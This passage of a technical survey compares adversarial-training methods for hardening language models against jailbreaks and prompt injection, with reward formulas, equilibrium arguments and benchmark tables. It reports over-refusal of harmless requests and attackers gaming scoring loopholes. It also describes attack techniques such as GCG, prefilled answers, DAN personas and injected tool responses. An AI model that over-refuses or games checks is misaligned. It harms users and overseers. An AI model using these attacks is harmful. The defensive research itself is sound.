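On Zephyr 7B, this reduced the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded to 15%. Persuasive rewritings and PAIR never succeeded, and GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time. Alternating between the two kinds of attack was less effective, leaving 22.5% of requests vulnerable, so placing one on top of the other seems to help. Adding GCG attacks to a tenth of the training data lowered the share to 7.5% but raised the cost of the run from about $11 to $80. By the same estimates, LAT cost about $8, CAT $20 and R2D2 $192.

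*MixAT* also directly tests whether renewing the attacks matters. In a static version, the researchers generated every attack against the original model and kept the rest of the method. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr (the 12.5% run scored slightly better than the one in the main results) and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. The increase is only five requests on Zephyr, but eleven on Llama. Fresh attacks therefore made the defender more robust, including to kinds of attack outside the training. The results for R2D2 and CAT show that fresh attacks cannot replace a variety of attacks.

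### The cost in refusals

MixAT made the models more robust, but it also made them refuse many more harmless requests. Before the training, all four models answered at least 98% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Afterward, Zephyr answered 74%, Llama 3 8B 40%, Qwen2.5-14B 40.4% and Qwen2.5-32B 47.2%.

Liu and colleagues report a much more extreme case for LAT. They compared their self-play method, Self-RedTeam, with LAT and with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT almost eliminated harmful responses. However, the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell as follows:

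| Model | Before training | After LAT | After Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.924 | 0.004 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 0.948 | 0.552 | 0.964 |

On a set of 250 requests, 0.004 is a single answer, so the Llama result is almost no evidence of whether LAT can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Circuit breakers, by contrast, preserved the models' abilities but barely improved safety. On one set of adversarial prompts, they lowered the harmful-response rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.303 to 0.297, while Self-RedTeam reached 0.179.

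Liu and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own method, so they had more reason to tune theirs carefully. Other results suggest that LAT need not do this much damage. In the MixAT tests, the Llama 3 8B model trained by Sheshadri and colleagues answered 63.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, and a version retrained by the MixAT team answered 84.4%. However, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of harmful requests with the retrained version, compared with 40% with the original. The MixAT team, who also had their own method to promote, found LAT hard to tune because small gains in robustness quickly reduced usefulness. Of the two LAT versions of Zephyr, one refused most harmless requests and the other could be made to answer nearly every harmful one. LAT's near-total refusal on Llama 3.1 probably came from a bad setting rather than a typical one, but the trade-off between robustness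 and usefulness appears in every study that measured it with XSTest.

Homemade tests can also miss over-refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues measured 99.8% compliance on harmless requests written by GPT-4, counting refusals by searching for stock refusal phrases. XSTest, which uses deliberately misleading wording, gave a much lower figure for their published Llama 3 model.

### Work since MixAT

Researchers still use latent and embedding attacks in 2026, mostly as one component among several. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the compute LAT needs, with a defence that avoids updating all the model's parameters and a less intensive way of computing the attacks. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies LAT to statements from a personality inventory, training the model to keep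 disagreeing with undesirable ones while the attack pushes it to agree. Neither method changes the limit on what a small perturbation can represent.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) addresses that limit. Its method, distributional adversarial training, starts from a harmful response and uses a generator to sample prompts that would naturally lead to it, instead of altering a harmful request. The reasoning is that a prompt matters in safety training because of the answer it triggers, so it need not stay close to a particular request. When training is limited, it is also better to train on prompts that people might plausibly write than on strings that almost nobody would. The method combines the sampled prompts with a local search for perturbations. Like MixAT, it gets its variety from text and its speed from continuous space, but it doesn't depend on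 a fixed list of rewriting strategies. Its coverage still depends on the generator and the harmful responses it starts from.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) raises a different problem, with the answer rather than the prompt. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it. R2D2 and CAT both train the defender to produce a fixed refusal, so most of what it learns may concern the first few words. Such a model looks safe in ordinary tests because it always opens with a refusal, but it may have learned nothing about how to stop if an attacker gets it past that opening. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the most successful attack on the LAT-trained Llama 3 was to write the start of its answer for it, which worked 6.8% of the time. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* therefore examines whether adversarial training can teach a model to correct an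 unsafe answer it has already begun.

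## Training an attacker model and a defender model together

A trained attacker model can rewrite a request as a story or an argument, which the small perturbations used in embedding and activation attacks cannot do. If the attacker is updated in the same run as the defender, its attacks can vary widely in form and still target the defender's current weaknesses.

Three systems from 2026 train an attacker and a defender together. Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, uses one model for both roles. AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, uses two models whose goals are not strictly opposed. GPT-Red, by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, trains one attacker against many defenders.

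### What joint training is meant to fix

Joint training is meant to keep the attacks matched to the current defender, unlike training on known bad prompts, which Paulus and colleagues call a static defence. It also changes what the attacker learns, since each patch to the defender lowers the reward for the attacks it blocks.

Suppose attack style A succeeds 60% of the time and style B 30%. Against a frozen defender, reinforcement learning shifts the attacker towards A, which remains the better choice throughout. In joint training, the defender meanwhile learns to resist A. Once A's success rate falls below 30%, B earns more reward and the attacker's updates start to favour it, even though B works no better than before.

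This only works if the attacker still tries B occasionally. If B makes up 5% of its attacks, a batch of 100 contains about five examples that the attacker can use to learn that B now gets a higher reward. If B's share has fallen to 0.01%, the attacker needs about 100 batches to produce one example. A short refresh interval therefore also helps by giving the defender a chance to patch one style before the attacker has abandoned the others.

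### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Liu and colleagues take 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak as seeds, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the current model and draw a batch of seeds.
2. Give the copy the attacker's instructions and have it rewrite half of the seeds. The other half stay as they are.
3. Give the same copy the defender's instructions and have it answer all the prompts.
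4. Have a classifier called WildGuard judge whether each prompt is harmful, whether each response is harmful, and whether each response is a refusal.
5. Calculate rewards for both roles and use them to update the shared weights.

A quarter of the defender's prompts are therefore plain harmful requests, a quarter are plain harmless ones, and the other half are rewritten versions of both kinds. The plain requests are useful because the WildJailbreak experiments showed that a model trained only on elaborate attacks can remain vulnerable to direct ones.

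In both roles, the model writes its reasoning before its prompt or answer, and the opponent sees only the prompt or answer. If the defender could read the attacker's reasoning, it would often see the plan for disguising the request, and it might learn to depend on a clue that no real attacker would supply. The judge ignores the reasoning too, so the defender can consider a harmful reading of a prompt without losing reward. But this means the rewards do nothing to keep the reasoning itself safe, which matters if a deployed product shows it to users.

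The defender's reward $R_D$ and the attacker's reward $R_A$ are

$$R_D=H+F+T_D,\qquad R_A=-H-F+T_A+V.$$

The terms work as follows:

- $H$ is $+r_{\text{harm}}$ if the response is harmless and $-r_{\text{harm}}$ if it is harmful.
- $F$ is $+r_{\text{refusal}}$ if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and $-r_{\text{refusal}}$ if it does the reverse.
- $T_D$ and $T_A$ reward each role for separating its reasoning from its answer correctly, and penalise it otherwise.
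- $V$ rewards the attacker if the judge puts the rewritten prompt in the same category as the seed, and penalises it otherwise.

The harm and refusal terms form a zero-sum game, because whatever one role gains from them the other loses. Setting every constant to 1 and leaving out the format and faithfulness terms gives these totals:

| Prompt | Defender's response | $H$ | $F$ | Defender | Attacker |
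|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If both roles follow the format and the attacker keeps the seed's intent, the remaining terms add 1 to the defender's total and 2 to the attacker's in every row, so they do not change how the outcomes rank for either role.

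A harmful answer costs the defender 4 points compared with a refusal, while an unnecessary refusal costs it 2 points compared with an answer. This affects what the defender learns to do when it is unsure. Suppose that a prompt has probability $h$ of being harmful, and that answering it would be harmful if so. Refusing earns $2h$ on average and answering earns $2-4h$, so refusing pays better whenever $h$ is above one third. With other constants, the threshold is

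$$h>\frac{r_{\text{refusal}}}{r_{\text{harm}}+2r_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

If the harm constant is three times the refusal constant, the threshold falls to one fifth and the defender learns to refuse more of the ambiguous requests. A developer can therefore adjust how cautious the model becomes by changing these two constants, without altering the attacks.

The table also shows that a safe answer to a harmful prompt earns the defender less than a refusal. This discourages responses that decline the harmful part of a request but offer something useful instead.

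The scoring depends on the judge's label for the rewritten prompt. If a harmful prompt is disguised so well that the judge labels it harmless, the defender's reward is $-1+1=0$ for a harmful answer and $+1-1=0$ for a refusal, so the scoring doesn't favour refusing. The attacker also loses the faithfulness reward. Training therefore favours attacks that get a harmful answer from the defender but that the judge still labels harmful. A judge that recognises more disguises would let the defender learn to refuse a wider range of attacks.

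The faithfulness reward has to be large enough to stop the attacker from ignoring its seed. With a harmless seed and every constant still set to 1, an attacker that keeps the prompt harmless gets a reward of 2 if the defender refuses and 0 if it answers. An attacker that turns the seed into a harmful request gets 2 if the defender gives a harmful answer and −2 if it refuses. If harmful requests succeed 80% of the time and the defender refuses 5% of harmless ones, the average reward is 1.2 for the unfaithful attacker and 0.1 for the faithful one. Once the defender has improved and harmful requests succeed only 20% of the time, the unfaithful attacker's average reward falls to −1.2.

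This may help explain why the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a frozen defender stayed faithful to its seeds only about 60% of the time. Because the defender never improved, unfaithful attacks may have kept earning reward. Doubling the faithfulness constant would remove this particular incentive even against a weak defender.

### Separate scales for the two roles

Training one model on opposite rewards creates a problem of scale. In reinforcement learning, an answer's advantage says how much better or worse it did than some baseline, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Liu and colleagues start from the reward, subtract a small penalty for drifting from the original model, and then standardise the result separately for each role:

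$$\hat A=\frac{A-\text{mean of }A\text{ for that role}}{\text{standard deviation of }A\text{ for that role}}.$$

Suppose the defender handles three prompts correctly and refuses one harmless prompt. Counting only the game rewards from the table above, the defender earns 2, 2, 2 and 0, while the attacker earns −2, −2, −2 and 0. If the rewards from both roles were pooled, their average would be zero. The attacker's best result and the defender's worst would then both have an advantage of zero, so neither role would learn anything from the most informative game.

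With separate averages, the defender's mean is 1.5 and the attacker's is −1.5. After standardising, the unnecessary refusal has an advantage of about −1.7 for the defender, and the prompt that provoked it has an advantage of about +1.7 for the attacker. The update therefore discourages the refusal and encourages the prompt, even though the same model wrote both. Liu and colleagues found this separation critical for learning both roles with one set of weights.

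The game rewards do not measure whether an answer is well written or useful, and training on them alone can make the model worse at ordinary conversation. The researchers therefore optionally add supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 harmless examples during the same run. The original model writes both the answers and the reasoning that might have led to them, so the examples mainly preserve what it could already do.

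Using one model for both roles saves memory because the developer does not have to hold or update a second one. Liu and colleagues also argue that a model attacking itself will find its own blind spots, whereas a separate attacker might lead the defender to overfit to that attacker's tactics. However, the attacker and defender may share blind spots, because a tactic the model rarely produces is unlikely to appear in its attacks.

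Training models of 3 to 14 billion parameters took two to four hours per run on four data-centre graphics processors. Without the extra fine-tuning, self-play took roughly 45% longer than training the same defender on fixed attacks. Most of the extra time comes from the attacker's own outputs, which increase the number of training samples by half.

### AdvGame: two models and goals that are not opposites

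Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker and defender should not share weights, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. They also argue that the two roles can interfere with each other, for example by making the attacker refuse to attack. AdvGame therefore uses a separate model for each role. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiments, both start as copies of the same model. In the Llama 3.1 8B experiments, the attacker starts from a version with its refusal behaviour removed, because the standard version refused to write attacks.

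They also object to the zero-sum reward. AdvGame's defender should answer harmless requests helpfully and respond to harmful ones with a deflection, meaning safe information on a related subject. The judge's instructions for harmful requests assign 8 to 10 points out of 10 to a good deflection, 3 to 5 to a flat refusal, and 0 to 2 to an answer that is unreadable or fully complies.

If the attacker's reward were simply the defender's reward with the sign reversed, making the defender produce gibberish would pay as well as getting it to comply. The following scores are invented but consistent with those instructions:

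| Defender's answer to a harmful request | Deflection score | Compliance score | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, swapped goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, related information | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker's reward is minus the deflection score, so the attacker gets the same reward whether the defender complies or outputs gibberish. It is also rewarded when the defender answers a harmless request with gibberish, since that does not help the user. If confusing the defender is easier than disguising a request, the attacker will learn to confuse it, and the defender will get little practice at recognising disguised requests.

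AdvGame avoids this by swapping the goals on the two kinds of seed:

| Seed | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | Compliance |
| Harmless | Compliance | Deflection |

The attacker now earns reward by making a harmful request look harmless or a harmless one look harmful. Gibberish is a poor result for both players, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

The gibberish argument applies less strongly to Self-RedTeam's rewards. If WildGuard labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, and every constant is set to 1, the attacker earns 0 when the defender answers a harmful prompt with gibberish, compared with 2 for a harmful answer. On a harmless prompt, the attacker earns −2 whether the defender answers with gibberish or properly. However, the defender would earn the full reward for answering a harmless prompt with gibberish. The penalty for drifting from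 the original model and the extra fine-tuning help prevent this.

### AdvGame's comparisons and updates

AdvGame's judge compares two answers instead of grading each one separately. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are inconsistent at giving absolute scores but better at choosing between two answers. A judge might score the same answer 6 one time and 8 the next, yet still reliably pick it over an answer that deflects less well. Comparisons may also make it harder for the models being trained to exploit quirks in the scoring.

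For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the judge checks whether each keeps the seed's intent. The defender writes two answers to each faithful prompt, without being told the seed or whether it was harmful. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt according to the defender's goal. It then compares the two winning answers according to the attacker's goal to decide which prompt was the better attack. If only one prompt is faithful, it wins automatically.

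One seed can therefore produce four answers, which give two comparisons for the defender and one for the attacker. The attacker's comparison uses the defender's better answers, so an attack that works only when the defender happens to respond badly gets little credit. The researchers borrowed this idea from optimistic methods in game theory, which train a player against a slightly improved version of its opponent.

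Both models then learn from their winning and losing examples with a DPO loss. For an attack prompt $x$, let $g(y)$ be the current defender's probability of giving answer $y$, divided by the original model's probability of giving it. With a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, the defender's loss is

$$\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{g(y_l)}{g(y_w)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

At the start the two models are identical, so the fraction equals 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the fraction becomes 1/4. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the loss then falls to about 0.63. The attacker's loss has the same form, with two attack prompts in place of the two answers.

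The reference model also keeps the attacks close to ordinary language. Paulus and colleagues chose this because they wanted to defend against readable attacks and thought filters could deal with strings of odd characters. So the defender trains on few attacks of the kind that GCG produces.

AdvGame generates prompts and answers using moving averages of model weights, which shift part of the way towards the latest weights after every update. The idea comes from a method in which each player responds to a blend of its current opponent and an original reference model. Sampling exactly from that blend would require a calculation over every possible answer, so researchers use averaged weights as an approximation.

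DPO suits this arrangement because it can learn from answers that a slightly different model wrote. AdvGame still generates new attacks at every step, but they come from an average of recent attackers and target an average of recent defenders. This makes the attacks slightly less up to date but the training smoother. The researchers also keep the averaged models as the final models.

AdvGame needs considerably more computation than Self-RedTeam. Each run used 16 data-centre GPUs, half for generating text and half for training, and stopped after 48 hours or 1,000 steps, whichever came first. That is up to 768 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 8 to 16 for Self-RedTeam. Some of the extra computation goes to running a larger judge, which has 32 billion parameters in the Qwen experiments and 70 billion in the Llama ones. AdvGame also produces a separate attacker that the developer can use to test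 other models.

### GPT-Red: one attacker against many defenders

GPT-Red mainly addresses prompt injection, so its training takes place inside tasks an AI agent might perform for a user. Wallace and colleagues built these from tasks OpenAI already used to train abilities such as browsing the web, reading email and writing code. The attacker may change one tool response or a small set of files, such as the text of a web page or a downloaded report, but not the user's or developer's instructions.

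Each iteration has seven steps:

1. Choose a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender to attack.
2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in a tool response, and give the attacker a goal and some limited information, such as the user's latest message.
3. Let the attacker draft attacks and test them on the defender until it submits one. Discard the test runs.
4. Check that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
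5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue the task from that point.
6. Score the attacker and the defender by the rules for that task.
7. Update both with reinforcement learning.

The attackers in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame write each prompt without testing it first, whereas GPT-Red can try a draft, read what the defender did and revise the attack. GPT-Red sometimes also receives the defender's token probabilities, which can show that a failed attack nearly succeeded. With the same number of queries, an untrained attacker that revised its attempts in this way succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts.

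The rewards in these tasks are usually asymmetric. For a prompt injection, the attacker has to achieve its malicious goal within the rules, while the defender has to ignore the attack and also complete the user's task. If each success earned 1 point, the possible results would be:

| Result | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | 1 | 0 |
| The attack fails and the defender completes the task | 0 | 1 |
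| The attack fails but the defender does not complete the task | 0 | 0 |

The last row makes the game non-zero-sum. It also discourages excessive caution, as harmless seeds do in the other two systems, because a defender that ignored all its tools to stay safe would fail most of its tasks.

Some of the other tasks are closer to zero-sum. In direct prompt injections, a program checks whether the defender broke the higher-priority instruction that the attack tried to override, and the rewards are often symmetric. In jailbreak tasks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer is to the most harmful one possible. The attacker trains to raise that score and the defender to lower it.

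### Keeping the attacks valid

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that earns reward, whether or not a real attacker could use it. For example, it might rewrite a part of the environment that an outsider could never reach. OpenAI's checks combine ordinary programs with language-model judges. They may require an attack to stay under a certain length or match the tool's normal output format. If the attacker replaces an image in a document, the new image must still contain the facts the defender needs for the user's task.

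The jailbreak tasks have two further filters. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, since the answer would give the user no new information. The other rejects prompts that do not resemble a plausible conversation.

Loopholes in the scoring are harder to close. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often used ambiguous requests for which the checking program counted a reasonable answer as a failure because it technically broke a rule. If such cases stay in the training data, the attacker gets better at finding mistakes in the checker, and the defender learns to avoid acceptable answers.

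### Why one defender was not enough

In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender that was learning at the same time. The attacker still often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Joint training rewards the attacker for switching strategies once the defender learns to resist the current one, but until then the attacker may still concentrate on whatever works best.

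Several defenders with different weaknesses make a single style less profitable. Suppose that there are three defenders, each open to one of the styles A, B and C. The right style succeeds 60% of the time and the other two succeed 5% of the time. An attacker that always uses A succeeds at an average rate of

$$\frac{60\%+5\%+5\%}{3}\approx 23\%.$$

An attacker that works out which defender it faces and chooses the matching style succeeds 60% of the time. The reward now favours learning all three styles and when to use each. The attacker can identify the defender by sending test queries before committing to an attack.

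The example also shows why the choice of defenders matters. If all three were weak against A, the attacker could use A every time and lose nothing. Several versions of the same model might well share such a weakness. Wallace and colleagues found it especially useful to include defenders that were highly robust to different types of attack.

In one demonstration, researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then replayed its attacks on each model against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to each model. Because all nine models were frozen, the demonstration does not show how a population of defenders behaves when they are learning too.

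For the full training run, GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against a set of OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The developers mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the model would keep general skills such as following instructions. The main product of the run was the attacker, and OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

### The designs side by side

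| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Yes | No | No |
| Zero-sum | Yes, apart from the format and faithfulness terms | No | Usually not |
| Reward type | Points based on a classifier's labels | Preferences between pairs, from a language-model judge | Task-specific checks and scores |
| Number of defenders | One | One | Many |
| Threat addressed | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks | Mainly prompt injection, with some jailbreaks |
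| Can the attacker test drafts? | No | No | Yes |
| Scale | 3 to 14 billion parameters; 4 processors for 2 to 4 hours | 7 to 8 billion parameters; 16 processors for up to 48 hours | Compute similar to the reinforcement learning behind a recent GPT-5 model |

Liu and colleagues use "self-play" for a single model that plays both attacker and defender, while Wallace and colleagues use it for an attacker and defenders with separate weights.

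Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would be safe at a Nash equilibrium of their zero-sum game, but this result does not automatically apply to games with other rewards.

Most of these features are independent of one another, so a developer could combine Self-RedTeam's classifier labels with two separate models, or let AdvGame's attacker test its drafts. A developer with a modest budget could also use a small population of defenders by adding saved versions of the defender as frozen opponents, which need no training but take extra compute to generate answers. These versions would probably share many weaknesses, however, so models from other families or with different safety training would push the attacker to vary its attacks more.

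## How joint training goes wrong

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender in Self-RedTeam, their single-model method for joint training, reached a Nash equilibrium, the defender would answer every prompt safely. Real training runs may never reach that equilibrium, and some of the ways they fail look like progress in the training curves.

### What the safety theorem guarantees

In the game behind the theorem, the attacker sends a prompt $y_A$, the defender answers it, and the judge gives the defender a reward $r$ between −1 and 1. The attacker receives the opposite. An unsafe answer earns the defender −1, and a safe one earns zero or more. Theorem 1 states that if $\pi_D^*$ is the defender's strategy at a Nash equilibrium, then

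$$r\big(y_A,\pi_D^*(y_A)\big)\ge 0\quad\text{for every prompt }y_A.$$

The proof assumes that a refusal always earns exactly zero, because it is safe but unhelpful. It has four steps:

1. Suppose that the equilibrium defender answers some prompt unsafely and earns −1.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time. An equilibrium attacker already does at least this well, so the defender's average reward must be −1.
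3. The defender could refuse everything instead and earn zero.
4. The defender would then gain by changing alone, so this was not an equilibrium.

The proof relies on the defender being able to refuse everything, which is also the theorem's weakness. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that always refusing can be an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer earns the defender more than zero, the defender loses nothing by refusing. The attacker cannot push a refusing defender's reward below zero, so neither gains by changing strategy. An ideal defender that refuses only when it must would earn the same reward against this attacker, so the theorem covers both a very useful model and one that always refuses.

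The objection holds only if the attacker avoids harmless prompts, which Self-RedTeam's training prevents. Half of its seed prompts are harmless. If every reward constant is set to 1, a defender that refuses only the harmful prompts earns an average reward of 2, compared with 1 for a defender that refuses everything. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, Self-RedTeam models answered 88.8% to 96.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points less than the original models.

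However, harmless seeds do not always stop a model from drifting towards refusal. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without written reasoning, it answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's jailbreak-style harmless prompts. With the full method, it answered 93.6%, but that method also included extra fine-tuning on harmless examples, so the reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

The theorem also describes a simpler game than the one the models play in training. Liu and colleagues treat the additional rewards for following the format and keeping the seed's intent as limits on which strategies are allowed. Training enforces these limits only through penalties, so the theorem applies only approximately. Even if it applied exactly, the defender would be protected only against attackers that obey the same limits.

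Joint training can also go wrong if the harm and refusal constants in the reward are equal. A harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels harmless then earns zero, the same as a refusal, so an equilibrium could include such answers. The proof carries over if the harm constant is larger, because those answers then earn a negative reward while refusals always earn a positive one.

Another gap concerns defenders that answer at random. Suppose a safe answer to some prompt earns 0.5, and the equilibrium attacker never sends that prompt. A defender that answered it harmfully one time in three would average

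$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.5)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-1)=0,$$

which satisfies the theorem. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, rule this out by using a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best answer to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Refusing always earns at least zero, so every answer the defender might give must do so as well. The conclusion is stronger because the assumption is stronger. A model gets no practice on prompts that nobody sends, and training has no direct way to make its answers to them optimal.

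Liu and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Their defender's harmlessness rate stabilised near 100% during training, but so did the rate for Defender-Only, their baseline trained on static attacks, and they attribute the baseline's score to overfitting. After Self-RedTeam training, the four models that already had standard safety training had learned to beat their own attacker, but they still gave harmful answers to between 21% and 54% of WildJailbreak's attacks.

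### When one model plays both roles

Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for attacking and defending, so an update meant for one role also changes the other. Let $g_D$ be the direction of weight change that most improves the defender's answers, and $g_A$ the direction that most improves the attacker's prompts. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_D$ changes the attacker's performance by about

$$\eta\,\langle g_A,g_D\rangle,$$

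where the brackets denote the inner product, which is negative when the two directions oppose each other. Suppose that both have length 1 and their inner product is −0.6. An update that adds them together improves each role at only 40% of the rate it would achieve alone.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that this conflict weakens the attacker and leaves the model merely consistent with itself. The model learns to avoid writing prompts that it can already resist, and does little to test its remaining weaknesses. Their analysis leaves out the separate instructions that assign the model each role. A large network might use those instructions to keep the two behaviours mostly apart, so the size of the conflict needs to be measured experimentally.

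Their remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and trains a separate adapter for each role. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has 128,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. Both roles still share the frozen model, but updating one adapter doesn't change the other.

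La Malfa and colleagues compared ABS with Self-RedTeam on three sizes of Qwen2.5. DAN is a collection of human-written jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona.

| Model | Training | WildGuardTest attacks (ASR) | WildJailbreak attacks (ASR) | DAN (ASR) | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 28.2% | 94.9% | 67.7% | 96.0% |
| 3B | Self-RedTeam | 23.4% | 88.5% | 60.3% | 93.2% |
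| 3B | ABS | 12.2% | 72.1% | 32.0% | 95.2% |
| 7B | None | 27.9% | 89.7% | 61.3% | 91.2% |
| 7B | Self-RedTeam | 17.8% | 72.6% | 42.3% | 88.8% |
| 7B | ABS | 16.9% | 75.6% | 38.3% | 88.4% |
| 14B | None | 14.6% | 84.5% | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| 14B | Self-RedTeam | 11.6% | 66.1% | 46.7% | 96.8% |
| 14B | ABS | 13.1% | 70.6% | 44.6% | 96.8% |

ABS was clearly better at 3 billion parameters and about level with Self-RedTeam at the larger sizes. (For the 7B ABS model, the paper also gives a harmless-request figure of 91.5%, which conflicts with the one in the table.)

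Besides separating the roles, ABS trains small adapters, whereas Self-RedTeam updates every weight. Updating every weight seems to have damaged the smallest model, whose average on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with Self-RedTeam but only to 73.8% with ABS. Part of the 3B gain may therefore come from using adapters rather than from separating the roles. Training one shared adapter for both roles would show how much the separation contributes.

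Cross-play, in which each method's attacker faces the other method's defender, gives more direct evidence about the attackers. The researchers ran it on 100 harmful requests and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers.

| Attacker | Defender | ASR at 3B | ASR at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

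The ABS attackers were about two to three times as successful as the Self-RedTeam attackers against the same original models, which supports the claim that sharing weights weakens the attacker. At the 3B model size, though, part of the gap came from basic failures. According to GPT-5.4's review, the Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an attack.

La Malfa and colleagues also conclude that the Self-RedTeam defenders are much more permissive, but the cross-play results support this less well. The two defenders faced different attackers, and the ABS attackers were stronger to begin with. At 7B, replacing the original model with the trained defender lowered the ASR from 24% to 18% for Self-RedTeam and from 9% to 6% for ABS, differences of six and three requests out of 100.

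Separate adapters also introduced a new instability. In one 7B run with rank-32 adapters, the model answered 90.4% of harmless requests after 50 steps but only 3.2% after 100. Over the same period, the ASR on HarmBench's attacks rose from 19.4% to 98.4%. La Malfa and colleagues report that collapsed models typically produce long strings of exclamation marks. The model was therefore probably writing nonsense that the classifiers could not label sensibly, rather than complying with nearly every harmful request and refusing nearly every harmless one.

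In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues train the attacker and defender as two separate, full models. They first give the attacker supervised fine-tuning on 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, because an ordinary Llama model often refused to write attacks. They then train the two models in turn, freezing one while they train the other. They don't require the defender to write out its reasoning, because doing so reduced its general ability.

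MAGIC's refusal reward depends on whether the original seed was harmful, whereas Self-RedTeam's depends on how the judge labels the rewritten prompt. Disguising a harmful seed therefore can't turn a harmful answer into a neutral result in MAGIC. But MAGIC's reward formula has no term for keeping the seed's intent. Suppose the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless request. With both constants set to 1, the defender gets 0 for a good answer and 2 for an unnecessary refusal. The attacker also scores higher when the defender gives the good answer than when it refuses a real attack (0 instead of −2). Unless something else keeps the rewrites faithful, this scoring could teach the defender to over-refuse.

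### A defender that wins too early

An attacker and defender trained as separate models can start out badly matched. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that when neither model had prior training for its role, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Once every attack fails, the defender has little left to learn from.

Their method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone against a frozen GPT-4.1, then against a Qwen2.5-7B defender that is also learning. The attacker and defender take turns training for ten steps each, for up to 500 steps in total. Both learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

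AdvGRPO also keeps one reward from dominating another by putting each score on the same scale within its group before combining them. If attack success varies from 0 to 1 across a group while prompt quality varies only from 0.6 to 0.7, and the scores are added without rescaling, attack success would determine almost every comparison.

The resulting defenders scored as follows:

| Defender | HarmBench (ASR) | WildJailbreak (ASR) | DAN (ASR) | WildGuardTest (ASR) | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
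|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Trained with a 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Trained with a 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

The defender trained against the larger attacker was safer but refused more than twice as many of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Each row comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

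The researchers tested parts of the method with three runs per version. Removing the curriculum raised the average ASR from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench and from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak results without the curriculum had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so that increase is uncertain. The curriculum's more consistent effect may be to prevent the occasional very poor run.

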